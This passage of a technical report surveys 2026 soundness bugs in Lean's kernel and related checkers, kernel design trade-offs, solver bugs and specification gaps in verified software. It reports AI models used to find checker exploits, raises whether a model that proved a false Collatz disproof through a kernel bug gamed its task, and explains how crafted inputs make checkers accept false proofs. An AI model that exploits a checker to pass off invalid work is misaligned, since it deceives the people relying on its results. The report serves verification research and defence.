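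The model therefore seems to have done much of the technical work. It is still unclear what Kumar asked it to do. The model did what he asked if he wanted a way to break the checkers, but it cheated if he asked it to settle the Collatz conjecture. The Lean Language Reference credits Kumar with discovering the bug and showing how to combine it with the one in nanoda, which fits the first possibility better but does not prove it.

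Someone who receives such a proof can't tell the two apart and doesn't need to. Either way, the case supports the Lean manual's advice to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### Equality, propositions and the machine underneath

In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) notes that all three require deliberately constructed input. They therefore endanger people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not those who only compile their own work.

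One concerned the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test is sound, meaning it never treats unequal expressions as equal, but it is incomplete and sometimes misses an equality that holds. For example, it may find that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to find that A equals C.

To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had already found equal. Once it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, all three were in one group, so it accepted A and C as equal. Without those earlier comparisons, it rejected the same pair. The kernel also skipped the groups whenever the two expressions had different hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints, so the result could also depend on an accidental hash match.

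Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that exploits hash collisions. While building the recursor for a new type, the kernel runs the same check twice, once to determine what information the recursor requires and once to write its computation rule. The file makes the two checks give different results, so the recursor requires four pieces of information for one of the type's constructors, but its rule supplies only three. This mismatch leads to a contradiction.

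The damage came from giving both answers, neither of which was a false claim of equality. Checking the soundness of each kernel operation separately would therefore have missed this fault.

The official kernel in Lean 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 wrongly accepted the file, and did so again when it rechecked the exported version. Kernels that build recursors in their own way rejected it. Lean now stores each result under the exact pair of expressions it concerns, so earlier queries no longer affect later ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) also describes a new check that every recursor the kernel generates agrees with its own rules.

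Another of Selsam's reports concerned how the kernel recognizes a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not allow data to be extracted from a proof. If one proof carried the value "true" and another carried "false", extracting them would make true equal false. The kernel therefore has to determine which types are propositions. When this computation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition and allowed the extraction, but it now rejects the expression.

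Nanoda accepted this proof of False too. Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug. They had to repair the official kernel in two places, because a second file contained a copy of the old test. Selsam's models had produced a variant that proved False through a recursor, without extracting any data directly. It is preserved in Lean Kernel Arena as *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*.

The third fault was in the runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could push it past its maximum. Lean could then free memory that was still in use, and someone could develop this error into a proof of False. The repair freezes the counter instead of letting it wrap around to zero.

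Lean also began to require a newer version of GMP, the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. Pollack had thought it unlikely that a fault underneath a checker would make it accept a bad proof. That is still reasonable for accidental failures, but the memory fault shows that someone can cause such a failure deliberately by searching for the right input.

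Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so the memory fault did not affect it. Lean4lean is a Lean program, so it does use that runtime. Kernels written by different people can still share a compiler, a runtime or an arithmetic library.

The table compares three kernels on the faults for which there are results or statements about each of them.

| Fault | Official kernel before repair | nanoda | lean4lean |
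|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (Collatz) | Accepted | Current version rejected; older version accepted through another bug | Shared the fault |
| Equality depending on earlier questions | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected in the Arena's test |
| Proposition not recognized | Accepted | Accepted | Believed unaffected |

### When a second kernel helps

In March 2026, four months before the Collatz case, de Moura argued for checking proofs with several kernels. He maintained this position in the postmortem, although Kumar's proof had passed two kernels. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date.

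He was right that a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, but the margin was only about four days. If Chen had reported the nanoda bug a week later, the current versions of both kernels would have accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture on the day Kumar published it.

How much a second kernel adds depends on where the bad proof comes from. Take accidents first. Let p be the probability that an accidental error gets past the official kernel, and q the probability that an error that has done so gets past the second kernel too. The probability that both accept it is

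*p × q*

If each kernel misses one error in a million and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same error only one time in a trillion. If the second kernel is a faithful copy of the first, q, the chance that it misses an error the first one missed, is close to 1, and the second check adds almost nothing. If their mistakes are partly related, say q = 0.1, the second kernel catches nine in ten of the errors that the first one missed, so the two together miss one error in ten million.

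When someone searches for bugs in several kernels, the search times roughly add, whereas the probabilities of accidents multiply. If it takes 100 hours to find a usable bug in one kernel and 150 hours in the other, the total is 250 hours plus the time needed to combine the bugs, because the searcher can work on the kernels one after the other and keep each success. A third kernel with similar weaknesses would add its own search time, but it would not make the total a million times larger.

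Combining the bugs can be the hard part. A file cannot contain a separate trick for each kernel, since the second kernel would reject the trick meant for the first. Both kernels have to wrongly accept the same step. The Collatz bug made this unusually easy because Lean's kernel ignored one position, which could therefore hold any expression that triggered nanoda's bug. Other pairs of bugs may be impossible to combine.

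A second kernel therefore helps most against a determined searcher if it has no bug that the searcher can find, or none that would let it accept the same invalid proof as the first kernel. Updating the kernels promptly also helps, because each repair forces the searcher to look for another bug in that kernel, but it doesn't protect against bugs that nobody has reported.

The summer's faults give a rough idea of q for proofs built to fool the official kernel. According to the release notes, the current nanoda caught three of the four faults known to survive export and missed the fourth, the failure to recognize a proposition. Four faults are far too few to estimate a rate, and the searchers had mostly looked for faults in the official kernel. An attacker who knew that the user also ran nanoda would have looked for faults in both.

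Nanoda would have caught the Collatz proof but not the unrecognized proposition, while lean4lean would probably have missed the first and caught the second. This is a good reason to check an important result with at least three kernels that are not copies of one another.

A second kernel reduces only the part of the checker's error rate c that comes from kernel bugs. It does not reduce the misstatement rate m. It also leaves open whether a kernel should contain so much, a question Paulson raised after the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

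### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs Lean kernels on a common set of tests and publishes the results. Breitner (2026) opened a discussion of the site, titled *Lean Kernel Arena*, on Lean's public chat in January. James E. Hanson soon pointed out that one of the kernels, nanoda, wrongly accepted one of the tests. It allowed "theorems" whose statements were not propositions.

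On 28 November 2026, the site listed 36 entries and 277 tests. Of the tests, 97 are invalid proofs that a kernel should reject, 150 are valid proofs that it should accept, and 30 are corner cases where either answer is allowed. The valid proofs matter because a program that rejected everything would otherwise get full marks. They range from definitions of a few hundred bytes to all of Mathlib (5.9 GB).

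The Arena ranks kernels by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. A kernel may decline a test, and the Arena doesn't count declines, crashes or timeouts as mistakes. So a kernel called mini, which declined 21 invalid proofs and 45 valid ones, ranks above lean4lean, which rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 valid ones. For protection from false proofs, the number of invalid proofs a kernel accepts matters more than its rank.

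| Kernel | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, Lean 4.35.0 | 0 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | 0 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | 0 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | 0 | 150 | 63 seconds |

The times are calculated from the number of processor instructions, so they don't depend on the machine. Nano-lean, the fastest entry, takes about a thirtieth of the official kernel's time. The times suggest that the extra running time is no longer a good reason to skip a second kernel, at least for a final check.

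Eleven entries gave the right answer on every valid and invalid proof. They therefore have none of the bugs that the tests cover, but the result is only weak evidence about bugs that nobody has found. Lean 4.28.0 accepts at least five of the current invalid proofs, which people wrote after its release and after the exploits of July and August. The tests are also public, so a kernel developer can fix each failure without removing a more general weakness.

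The results also show whether separately written kernels tend to make the same mistakes. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, with 29 wrong acceptances in total. Some of these entries are obviously related, such as metalean-slow and metalean-fast. If we exclude metalean-slow and nanoclo-fortran, whose name suggests a link to nanoclo, seven kernels remain, with 19 wrong acceptances between them.

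There are nine cases in which a pair of kernels accepted the same invalid proof. If each kernel's mistakes fell at random among the 97 tests, we would expect about 1.5. The tests are not a random sample, since people write them where they expect trouble, but a searcher would look in the same places. So in practice q is probably much higher than it would be if the kernels' mistakes were fully independent.

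The mistakes also cluster around nested inductive types, the feature behind the Collatz bug. Five tests of these types account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances, and six entries wrongly accept the same test. Nested types are hard to implement, so programmers who have never seen each other's code can still get the same part wrong.

The number of kernels that accept a proof is a poor measure of how much independent checking it has had. Two of the Arena's 36 entries, kefir and kefir-wasm, are two builds of the same version of the same source code. Before choosing a second kernel, a user should find out whether it has its own code for inductive types and whether it runs on Lean's runtime.

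## Choosing what to trust: kernel size, solvers and compiled evaluation

Many of Lean's 2026 kernel bugs were in features that some other proof assistants leave out of their kernels. Choosing a proof assistant therefore also means choosing how much code to trust and how difficult that code's task is.

### Three designs

HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels in serious use. A commenter on Hacker News says it is about 500 lines in a single file. The kernel implements ten rules of inference, three axioms and two ways of adding definitions. It does almost no computation, so code outside the kernel has to derive even 2 + 2 = 4 from the rules, one inference at a time. Outside code also constructs inductive types and recursive functions from simpler objects and proves that they behave properly. A bug in that code may make the construction fail, but it won't produce a false theorem.

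The 500 lines do not include OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. Because HOL Light follows the LCF design, it relies on OCaml's type system to stop other code from creating a "theorem" without using the rules. Another commenter warned against taking this protection for granted, since even Rust, a language known for its safety, has a hole in its type system.

The kernels of Lean and Rocq do more. Both have built-in rules for inductive types and can evaluate recursive functions. Lean's kernel is several thousand lines of C++, and Rocq's is tens of thousands of lines, mostly OCaml.

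A kernel has to restrict recursion. If it accepted a function on the natural numbers with f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Rocq's kernel includes a guard checker, which tests whether each recursive call is on a smaller argument. Carneiro (2025) notes in *Lean4Lean* that this checker has been a source of soundness bugs. Lean's kernel doesn't need a guard checker because the elaborator rewrites recursive definitions in terms of recursors, but the code that generates the recursors is then the hard part to get right.

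The program verification tools Dafny, Verus and F* rely on far more trusted code. The programmer writes a program, its specification and some hints. The tool then generates a formula stating that some input makes the program violate its specification, and sends it to an SMT solver (usually Z3), which decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists, the tool reports success. The programmer may not have to write any proof steps.

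The code that prepares the formula matters as much as the solver. Suppose a function returns x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise, and the specification requires that the result is never negative. If the tool treats x as an unbounded integer, the formula is unsatisfiable, and a perfect solver will report that. But a 32-bit integer can be −2,147,483,648, whose negation is too large for 32 bits, and on many machines the function then returns the same negative number.

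| Design | Rough size of the trusted code | What it contains | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 500 lines, plus OCaml | Basic rules of logic and definition | A kernel one person can read in a day |
| Lean | Thousands of lines | Inductive types, evaluation, arithmetic | Stored proofs that other kernels can recheck |
| Rocq | Tens of thousands of lines | The same, plus a guard checker | Stored proofs and fast evaluation |
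| Dafny, Verus, F* | Hundreds of thousands of lines | A solver and the code that writes its formulas | Automatic proofs of most routine steps |

Apart from the figure for HOL Light, these sizes are only orders of magnitude.

### Why Lean's kernel does so much

In July 2026, after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Paulson asked on his blog, Machine Logic, why Lean puts so much in its kernel. He acknowledged that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which he helped to create, but his complaint was about design. Isabelle and HOL Light build recursive functions outside the kernel, which takes hard work but adds nothing to the trusted code. He wrote that only systems that keep proofs as objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel".

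Readers on Hacker News gave two reasons for the larger kernels. The first is that a system that keeps its proofs needs larger steps, or the files become enormous, while a system that discards each step can take millions of tiny ones. This is a serious argument, because comparator and independent kernels can recheck a Lean proof only if Lean has kept it.

The second reason is computation. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, a user can write a program f that tries every possible divisor of n up to its square root, and prove once that n is prime whenever f(n) returns true. The user then has to show that f(1,000,003) returns true, which takes 999 divisions. In HOL Light, code outside the kernel has to derive the result of each division from the kernel's inference rules. Lean's kernel can run f itself, so the stored proof only has to refer to f and the number.

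This method is called proof by reflection. According to another Hacker News thread, Harrison, the author of HOL Light, concluded in 1995 that nobody had convincingly shown it to be useful in practice. Georges Gonthier later used it in Rocq for his proof of the four colour theorem, with the kernel doing the calculations.

Some readers sided with Paulson. One would prefer a kernel with a very simple meaning, to which users could add faster procedures after proving them correct. Another pointed out that Isabelle doesn't lose a proof when it discards the steps, because anyone can rerun the script, which is still in the file. That is true, but rerunning the script requires all of Isabelle, while checking a stored proof requires only a checker.

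Paulson had already criticized Lean's stored proofs in April. A reader called nrds replied that Paulson seemed to imagine one massive proof with every definition unfolded. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, later proofs instead cite it by name. But Lean does write each theorem's proof to disk, so Paulson was right that it keeps something LCF systems throw away.

The two replies justify having evaluation and arithmetic in the kernel. They are less convincing about nested inductive types, since Lean 3 also stored its proofs and managed without kernel support for these types.

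### Is a smaller kernel safer?

Lean's history offers a rough test of whether a larger kernel has more soundness bugs. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers then added large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections to the kernel to make it faster, and soundness bugs followed. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes, from August 2026, list twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, two of which involved nested inductive types.

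This is some evidence for Paulson's view, but Lean 3 had fewer users, and its developers had retired it before language models became good at finding such bugs.

A short kernel is easier to read, but this helps only if people read it. Verifiers for the proof system Metamath do little more than substitute one string of symbols for another. Even so, a commenter on Hacker News found soundness bugs in a couple of the major verifiers, and blamed the small number of people who use Metamath and study its code.

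A short kernel is also easier to reimplement. Metamath's users run several verifiers written by different people on every proposed change to the main library. One run over more than 47,000 theorems took only 6.35 seconds, according to another Hacker News comment. Lean's kernel is also small enough for this approach. The Lean Kernel Arena includes kernels written in COBOL, Fortran, TeX, Solidity and x86 assembly.

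Rewriting can also reveal that people read the rules differently. *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) announced a "plausibly correct" verifier that OpenAI's Codex had completed in Lean. It has a separate mode for each of two existing verifiers, whose interpretations of the rules differ in some details. Such differences can arise in any system, as they did in Metamath.

Kernel size is most misleading when a short piece of code implements a difficult rule. For example, every proof assistant must forbid circular definitions, and in 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL had missed a case. Isabelle lets users name a constant before they define it. Let c be a truth value, and let T be the type whose members are "true" and c. Define c to mean that T has more than one member. If c is true, both members are the same, so T has one member and c is false.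 If c is false, T has two members, so c is true.

Isabelle checked for circular definitions only among constants, so it missed this one, which passed through a type. The developers fixed the check so that it also follows types. Kubota argued in a message to Isabelle users that this was a flaw in the logical kernel rather than a trick with the programming language. HOL Light avoided the bug because it has a simpler rule to implement, which introduces each constant together with its definition. That simplicity matters more than having fewer lines of code.

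### When a solver gives the wrong answer

Solvers can have soundness bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in cvc5, a widely used SMT solver. Several tools use cvc5 to verify zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. These programs do their arithmetic in finite fields, where numbers wrap around at a large prime.

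While testing its own verification tool, NAVe, TBTL noticed that cvc5 called a formula unsatisfiable although it had solutions. The team reduced the formula to a single equation:

*2w₀ + w₁ = 4*

One solution is w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4, and another is w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0.

The fault was in a shortcut for sums of bits. If b₀, b₁ and so on are all 0 or 1, a sum b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … with n terms is at most 2ⁿ − 1. With two bits, the maximum is 3, so 4 is impossible. But the formula did not require w₀ and w₁ to be bits, and cvc5 applied the limit before checking whether they were. The repair moved six lines of code so that the check comes first. The cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

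NAVe and the open-source version of another tool, Picus, both used this part of cvc5. Either could have reported a faulty program as verified, though TBTL does not describe a case where this happened.

"Satisfiable" is an easy answer to check, because the solver can supply a solution and anyone can substitute it into the formula. To make "unsatisfiable" checkable, the solver has to produce a certificate. For polynomial equations f₁ = 0, …, fₖ = 0, one kind of certificate is a list of polynomials g₁, …, gₖ such that

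*g₁f₁ + … + gₖfₖ = 1*

If the equations had a common solution, every f would be 0 there, so the left-hand side would be 0, not 1. The checker only has to multiply and add. In TBTL's example, f is 2w₀ + w₁ − 4, which is 0 when w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4, so no polynomial g can make gf equal to 1. Therefore, cvc5 could not have produced a valid certificate of this kind for its wrong answer.

Certificates like this can take a lot of computation. In a field with p elements, every element satisfies wᵖ = w, and a certificate may have to use that equation for each variable. In TBTL's example, p is a prime with 77 digits. cvc5's finite-field solvers avoid these equations because computing with them is too slow.

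SAT solvers, which handle only true-or-false variables, routinely produce certificates, and cvc5 can produce them for many other kinds of formula. But Dafny, Verus and F* normally accept Z3's answer without a certificate. Even with one, the user would have to trust the certificate checker and the code that wrote the formula. If that code treated a 32-bit integer as unbounded, for example, the certificate would not reveal the mistake.

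Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves facts about fixed-width integers, sends problems to a SAT solver and checks the solver's certificates with a program that Lean's developers proved correct. This check means users don't have to trust the solver. But to make it fast enough, the developers chose to run the checker as compiled native code, so users do have to trust Lean's compiler.

### What native evaluation adds

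Native evaluation uses compiled code to settle a step of a proof. For example, a Lean user can prove that 1,000,003 is prime by writing `native_decide`. Lean compiles and runs a program that tests whether the number is prime. If the program returns true, Lean adds an axiom that it does, and the kernel uses this axiom to complete the proof without repeating the calculation. This can be far faster than evaluation inside the kernel, which works by rewriting expressions.

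Compiled evaluation adds the compiler, the runtime and the libraries they use to the trusted computing base. It also adds the separate, faster implementations that Lean functions can have for compiled programs. These may be written in C, and Lean does not require a proof that they agree with the definitions the kernel uses. For this reason, Carneiro calls compiled evaluation "unsound by design" and left it out of lean4lean. He adds that Mathlib and many other mathematical projects avoid it completely.

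How much a user has to trust depends on who wrote the proof. An honest proof that 1,000,003 is prime relies only on the functions that the calculation runs, mostly basic arithmetic. Someone who wants to deceive the user can search the whole library for a function whose two versions disagree. A single disagreement is enough to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

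### The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented one short enough to fit in a screenshot, with Lean's blue ticks. It depended on a bug that the security company had found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

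The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, far beyond the string's end, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while native evaluation "proved" that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction.

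The compiled version of one string function failed. The kernel correctly derived the theorem from a false axiom, so this was not a kernel soundness bug, as Trail of Bits stressed. The formal statement was not at fault either.

The proof's dependence on compiled code is visible in the output of `#print axioms`, which lists the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The ticks alone would have misled a reader, but printing the axioms would have given them a reason to question the proof. Comparator would reject the proof if the user permitted only the standard three.

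Trail of Bits concludes that more work on lean4lean and other kernels is necessary. That is good advice in general, but it would not have solved this problem, because a second kernel would receive the false claim as an axiom, and kernels do not test whether axioms are true. Allowing only a short list of axioms protects the user.

The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The compiled function also had a memory-safety problem, and Lean's developers merged a fix for it about three hours after the report. They removed the remaining disagreement between the compiled function and its definition five days after the report, and the first release candidate of Lean 4.34.0 contains that patch. The patch repairs only this function, and native evaluation still depends on every other function whose compiled version differs from its definition.

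### Proving a kernel correct

Researchers can also prove that a kernel of any size follows its rules. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, is the most complete example. It is a version of HOL Light proved to output only statements that follow from HOL Light's logic. The proof covers the machine code because Candle builds on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Candle's developers later added a fast evaluation function to the kernel and verified that too. The function provides some of the speed of built-in computation without requiring users to trust unverified code.

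A Candle user still has to trust the processor, the mathematical model of that processor, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. The user must also accept the assumptions from set theory that the proof relies on.

MetaRocq is a verified checker for Rocq, written in Rocq. Its developers have proved that it accepts only correct proofs and that it rejects no correct proof in the part of the logic it covers. According to Carneiro's paper, it cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features. One, which is being worked on, is eta-conversion, the rule that a function f equals the function that sends x to f(x). MetaRocq also assumes that the guard checker is correct.

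Carneiro worked in the opposite order on lean4lean, first writing a kernel that could check all of Mathlib and then beginning to verify it. He has proved that its four central functions, which infer types, simplify expressions and test equality, meet their specifications. This means lean4lean can correctly check an expression against a fixed collection of earlier definitions.

The proofs do not yet cover inductive types, projections or the addition of new declarations. Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without adding declarations. The first two matter just as much in practice, since the Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types and the failure to recognize a proposition affected projections.

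The specification of the equality test also allows the inconsistent answers that led Lean's official kernel to accept a proof of False in 2026. It requires two expressions to be equal whenever the test returns true, but doesn't require the test to give the same answer each time. Ruling out such faults will also require a proof about recursors.

Even the incomplete verification has exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. Each expression carries a 20-bit number that records which outside variables it may refer to. An extremely deep expression could make this number overflow. Lean then printed an error but carried on with the value 0, which means there are no such variables, so the kernel could treat different expressions as equal. Carneiro discovered the bug when he tried and failed to prove that the number was always right.

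Lean now stops when the overflow occurs. This prevents the false result but doesn't fully repair the proof, because Lean's logic can't express that the program would have crashed first. So Carneiro's verification still relies on an assumption about this number that he describes as unsound.

In late November 2026, lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, including `navier-stokes-euler`, a 1.5 GB file, so a project with large proofs cannot yet count on lean4lean to accept them.

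Even a verified kernel depends on some assumptions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a full correctness proof has to assume something stronger. Carneiro's earlier work proved that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent with the added assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. That proof does not directly cover Lean 4, because Lean 4's logic adds nested inductive types and a new rule for structures.

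### Moving inductive types out of the kernel

It may be easier to remove a difficult feature from a kernel than to verify it. In *Inductive constructions*, posted on Lean's public chat, Johnson (2022) reported that he had rebuilt all the inductive types in Lean's core file from only three: the false proposition, the natural numbers and a type of pairs. He asked why the kernel needed a general mechanism for inductive types at all.

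Lean 3 handled part of the work on inductive types outside its kernel. The kernel accepted one inductive type at a time, and other code translated anything more complicated into that form. Suppose a user defines "even" and "odd" together: 0 is even, n + 1 is odd if n is even, and n + 1 is even if n is odd. The translation replaces the two definitions with a single one, Parity, which takes a label as well as a number. Parity(even, n) means that n is even, and Parity(odd, n) means that n is odd. The kernel checks Parity like any other type.

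Lean 4's developers moved this work into the kernel because the translation was slow. Carneiro explains that for nested types the kernel still performs essentially the same translation, which is now part of the trusted code. The Collatz bug arose in that translation. If code outside the kernel had done the translation, the kernel would have checked everything that entered the environment, and the mistake probably could not have led to a proof of False.

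Moving nested types out of the kernel again would make some proofs slower to check. It would also leave a risk of misstatement, since a faulty translation could produce a valid type that doesn't mean what the user intended. Readers of a theorem about that type would have to trust the translation or inspect its result. So far, Lean's developers have responded to the 2026 bugs by adding checks to the kernel, and Lean 4.33.0 still handles nested types there.

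## Verified software: missing requirements and unverified surroundings

A theorem about a program is usually meant to establish what happens when a computer runs that program. Such a theorem can mislead in two further ways. The specification may omit something the program has to do. The compiler, runtime, operating system or hardware may also fail to behave as expected, and a theorem about a function in Lean or Rocq does not cover them.

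A specification usually has two parts. The precondition P lists what the program may assume about its input x, and the postcondition Q lists what must be true of its output. A program f meets the specification if

*P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)), for every input x*

As with other formal statements, adding a condition to P or removing one from Q makes this easier to prove.

### A sorting program that returns an empty list

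Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of natural numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

`theorem sort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) : (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)`

The condition means that no element is larger than a later one. This program meets it:

`def sort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []`

An empty list has no elements in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and has a very short proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

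Some obvious repairs are not enough. If the output only has to be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If the same numbers only have to appear in both lists, it can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Even with both conditions, it can turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. Each number has to occur equally often in both lists, which makes the output a permutation of the input:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List ℕ) :
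    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

For natural numbers, only one list meets both conditions, so this specification fully determines the output, but it does not limit the running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one would also satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

Running time can also be a security requirement. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of an encryption library whose running time depends on the secret key, which lets an attacker learn about the key by timing the library. A proof that the library computes the right output would not reveal this flaw. Somebody has to include constant running time in the specification.

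De Moura also argues that a program can be fitted to its tests, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. This holds only if the specification is right, since the proof about the empty-list program also covers all inputs. He suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then having an AI system write a fast version and prove that the two always agree. For sorting, the slow program could insert each number into its place in a growing list. Nobody can then forget a condition on the output, though any mistake in the slow program becomes part of the specification.

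### The lean-zip library

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. In early 2026, Kim Morrison had Claude write it with minimal guidance. The Lean code passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved that

*decompress(compress(data, level)) = data*

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GB. The size limit comes from the way Claude wrote the proof, and de Moura expects such limits to disappear as the tools improve. In de Moura's slides for a March 2026 talk, *Lean*, he described the code as proved "for every possible input", which overlooks the limit.

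This theorem would also hold for a library that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing. Lean-zip has other theorems about parts of the compression method, and the tests are evidence that it handles real zlib files. However, the round-trip theorem covers decompression only of data that lean-zip compressed, and files from other sources may be damaged or malicious.

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the library with such files. Its author removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent doing the testing might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on many altered inputs and check for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, they found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they found two other faults.

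The first was a denial-of-service vulnerability in the code that opens ZIP archives. The code read a size from the archive and requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A tiny archive with an enormous size written in it could therefore crash the program. The `unzip` program makes this check. Lean-zip's archive code had no theorems, so the missing check did not contradict anything Claude had proved.

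The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To create an array, the runtime added the size of a short header to the requested size. For an extremely large request, the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved too little memory and could write past the end of it. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The repair, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)*, checks the arithmetic and reports an out-of-memory error if the sum overflows. Lean's developers released the same repair for Lean 4.28 on the same day.

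A smaller kernel would have prevented neither fault. The kernel correctly accepted the theorems it was given, but none of them was about the archive code, and the runtime error occurred while the compiled program was running. Proving that the archive code never requests more memory than the file's size would have prevented the first fault. It would also have stopped a malicious archive from triggering the second through lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed.

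### Where verified systems have failed

Earlier studies found a similar pattern. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The systems' developers had verified the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are hard to get right. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

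Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's servers regularly saved a snapshot of their data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang.

One of the eleven appeared in code generated from a verified Rocq function. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof about the function was still valid, but it did not cover memory use.

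Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. A network can deliver a message twice, and if the message is "add 1 to the counter", the counter would then be wrong. IronFleet had code to discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include executing each request exactly once. They then added a comment to the source code saying so. The comment was needed because anyone using such a system for a bank account will assume that it handles each payment once.

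The other three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. The worst was in the build tool, which read the verifier's report only as far as the error count and missed a later message that the solver had crashed. The tool then reported success, even for a program that asserted False. This was a harness failure, much like the one behind DeepSeek's missing theorems.

The other study tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported about 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved in Rocq that its main passes preserve the meaning of a program. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert.

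Six of these bugs made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in its unverified front end, which prepared the C program for the verified passes. One affected the test `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the test should always succeed, but it failed in the code CompCert generated. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty instructions.

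The table omits CompCert's remaining bugs, which made the compiler crash.

| Location of the fault | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols or compiler passes | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or processor model | 2 | 2 |
| Unverified code next to the verified part | 11 | 6 |
| Verification tools | 3 | None reported |

Every other compiler in the Csmith study had bugs in its optimization passes, but testing that took about six years of processor time found none in CompCert's. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, and none in the verified systems they studied. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems supports the view that verification works on the parts it covers.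 CompCert's main developer responded to the Csmith results by verifying more of the front end.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference by the number of mistakes it takes to cause a failure. A single mistake can break unverified code, but verified code fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the verifier lets that mistake through.

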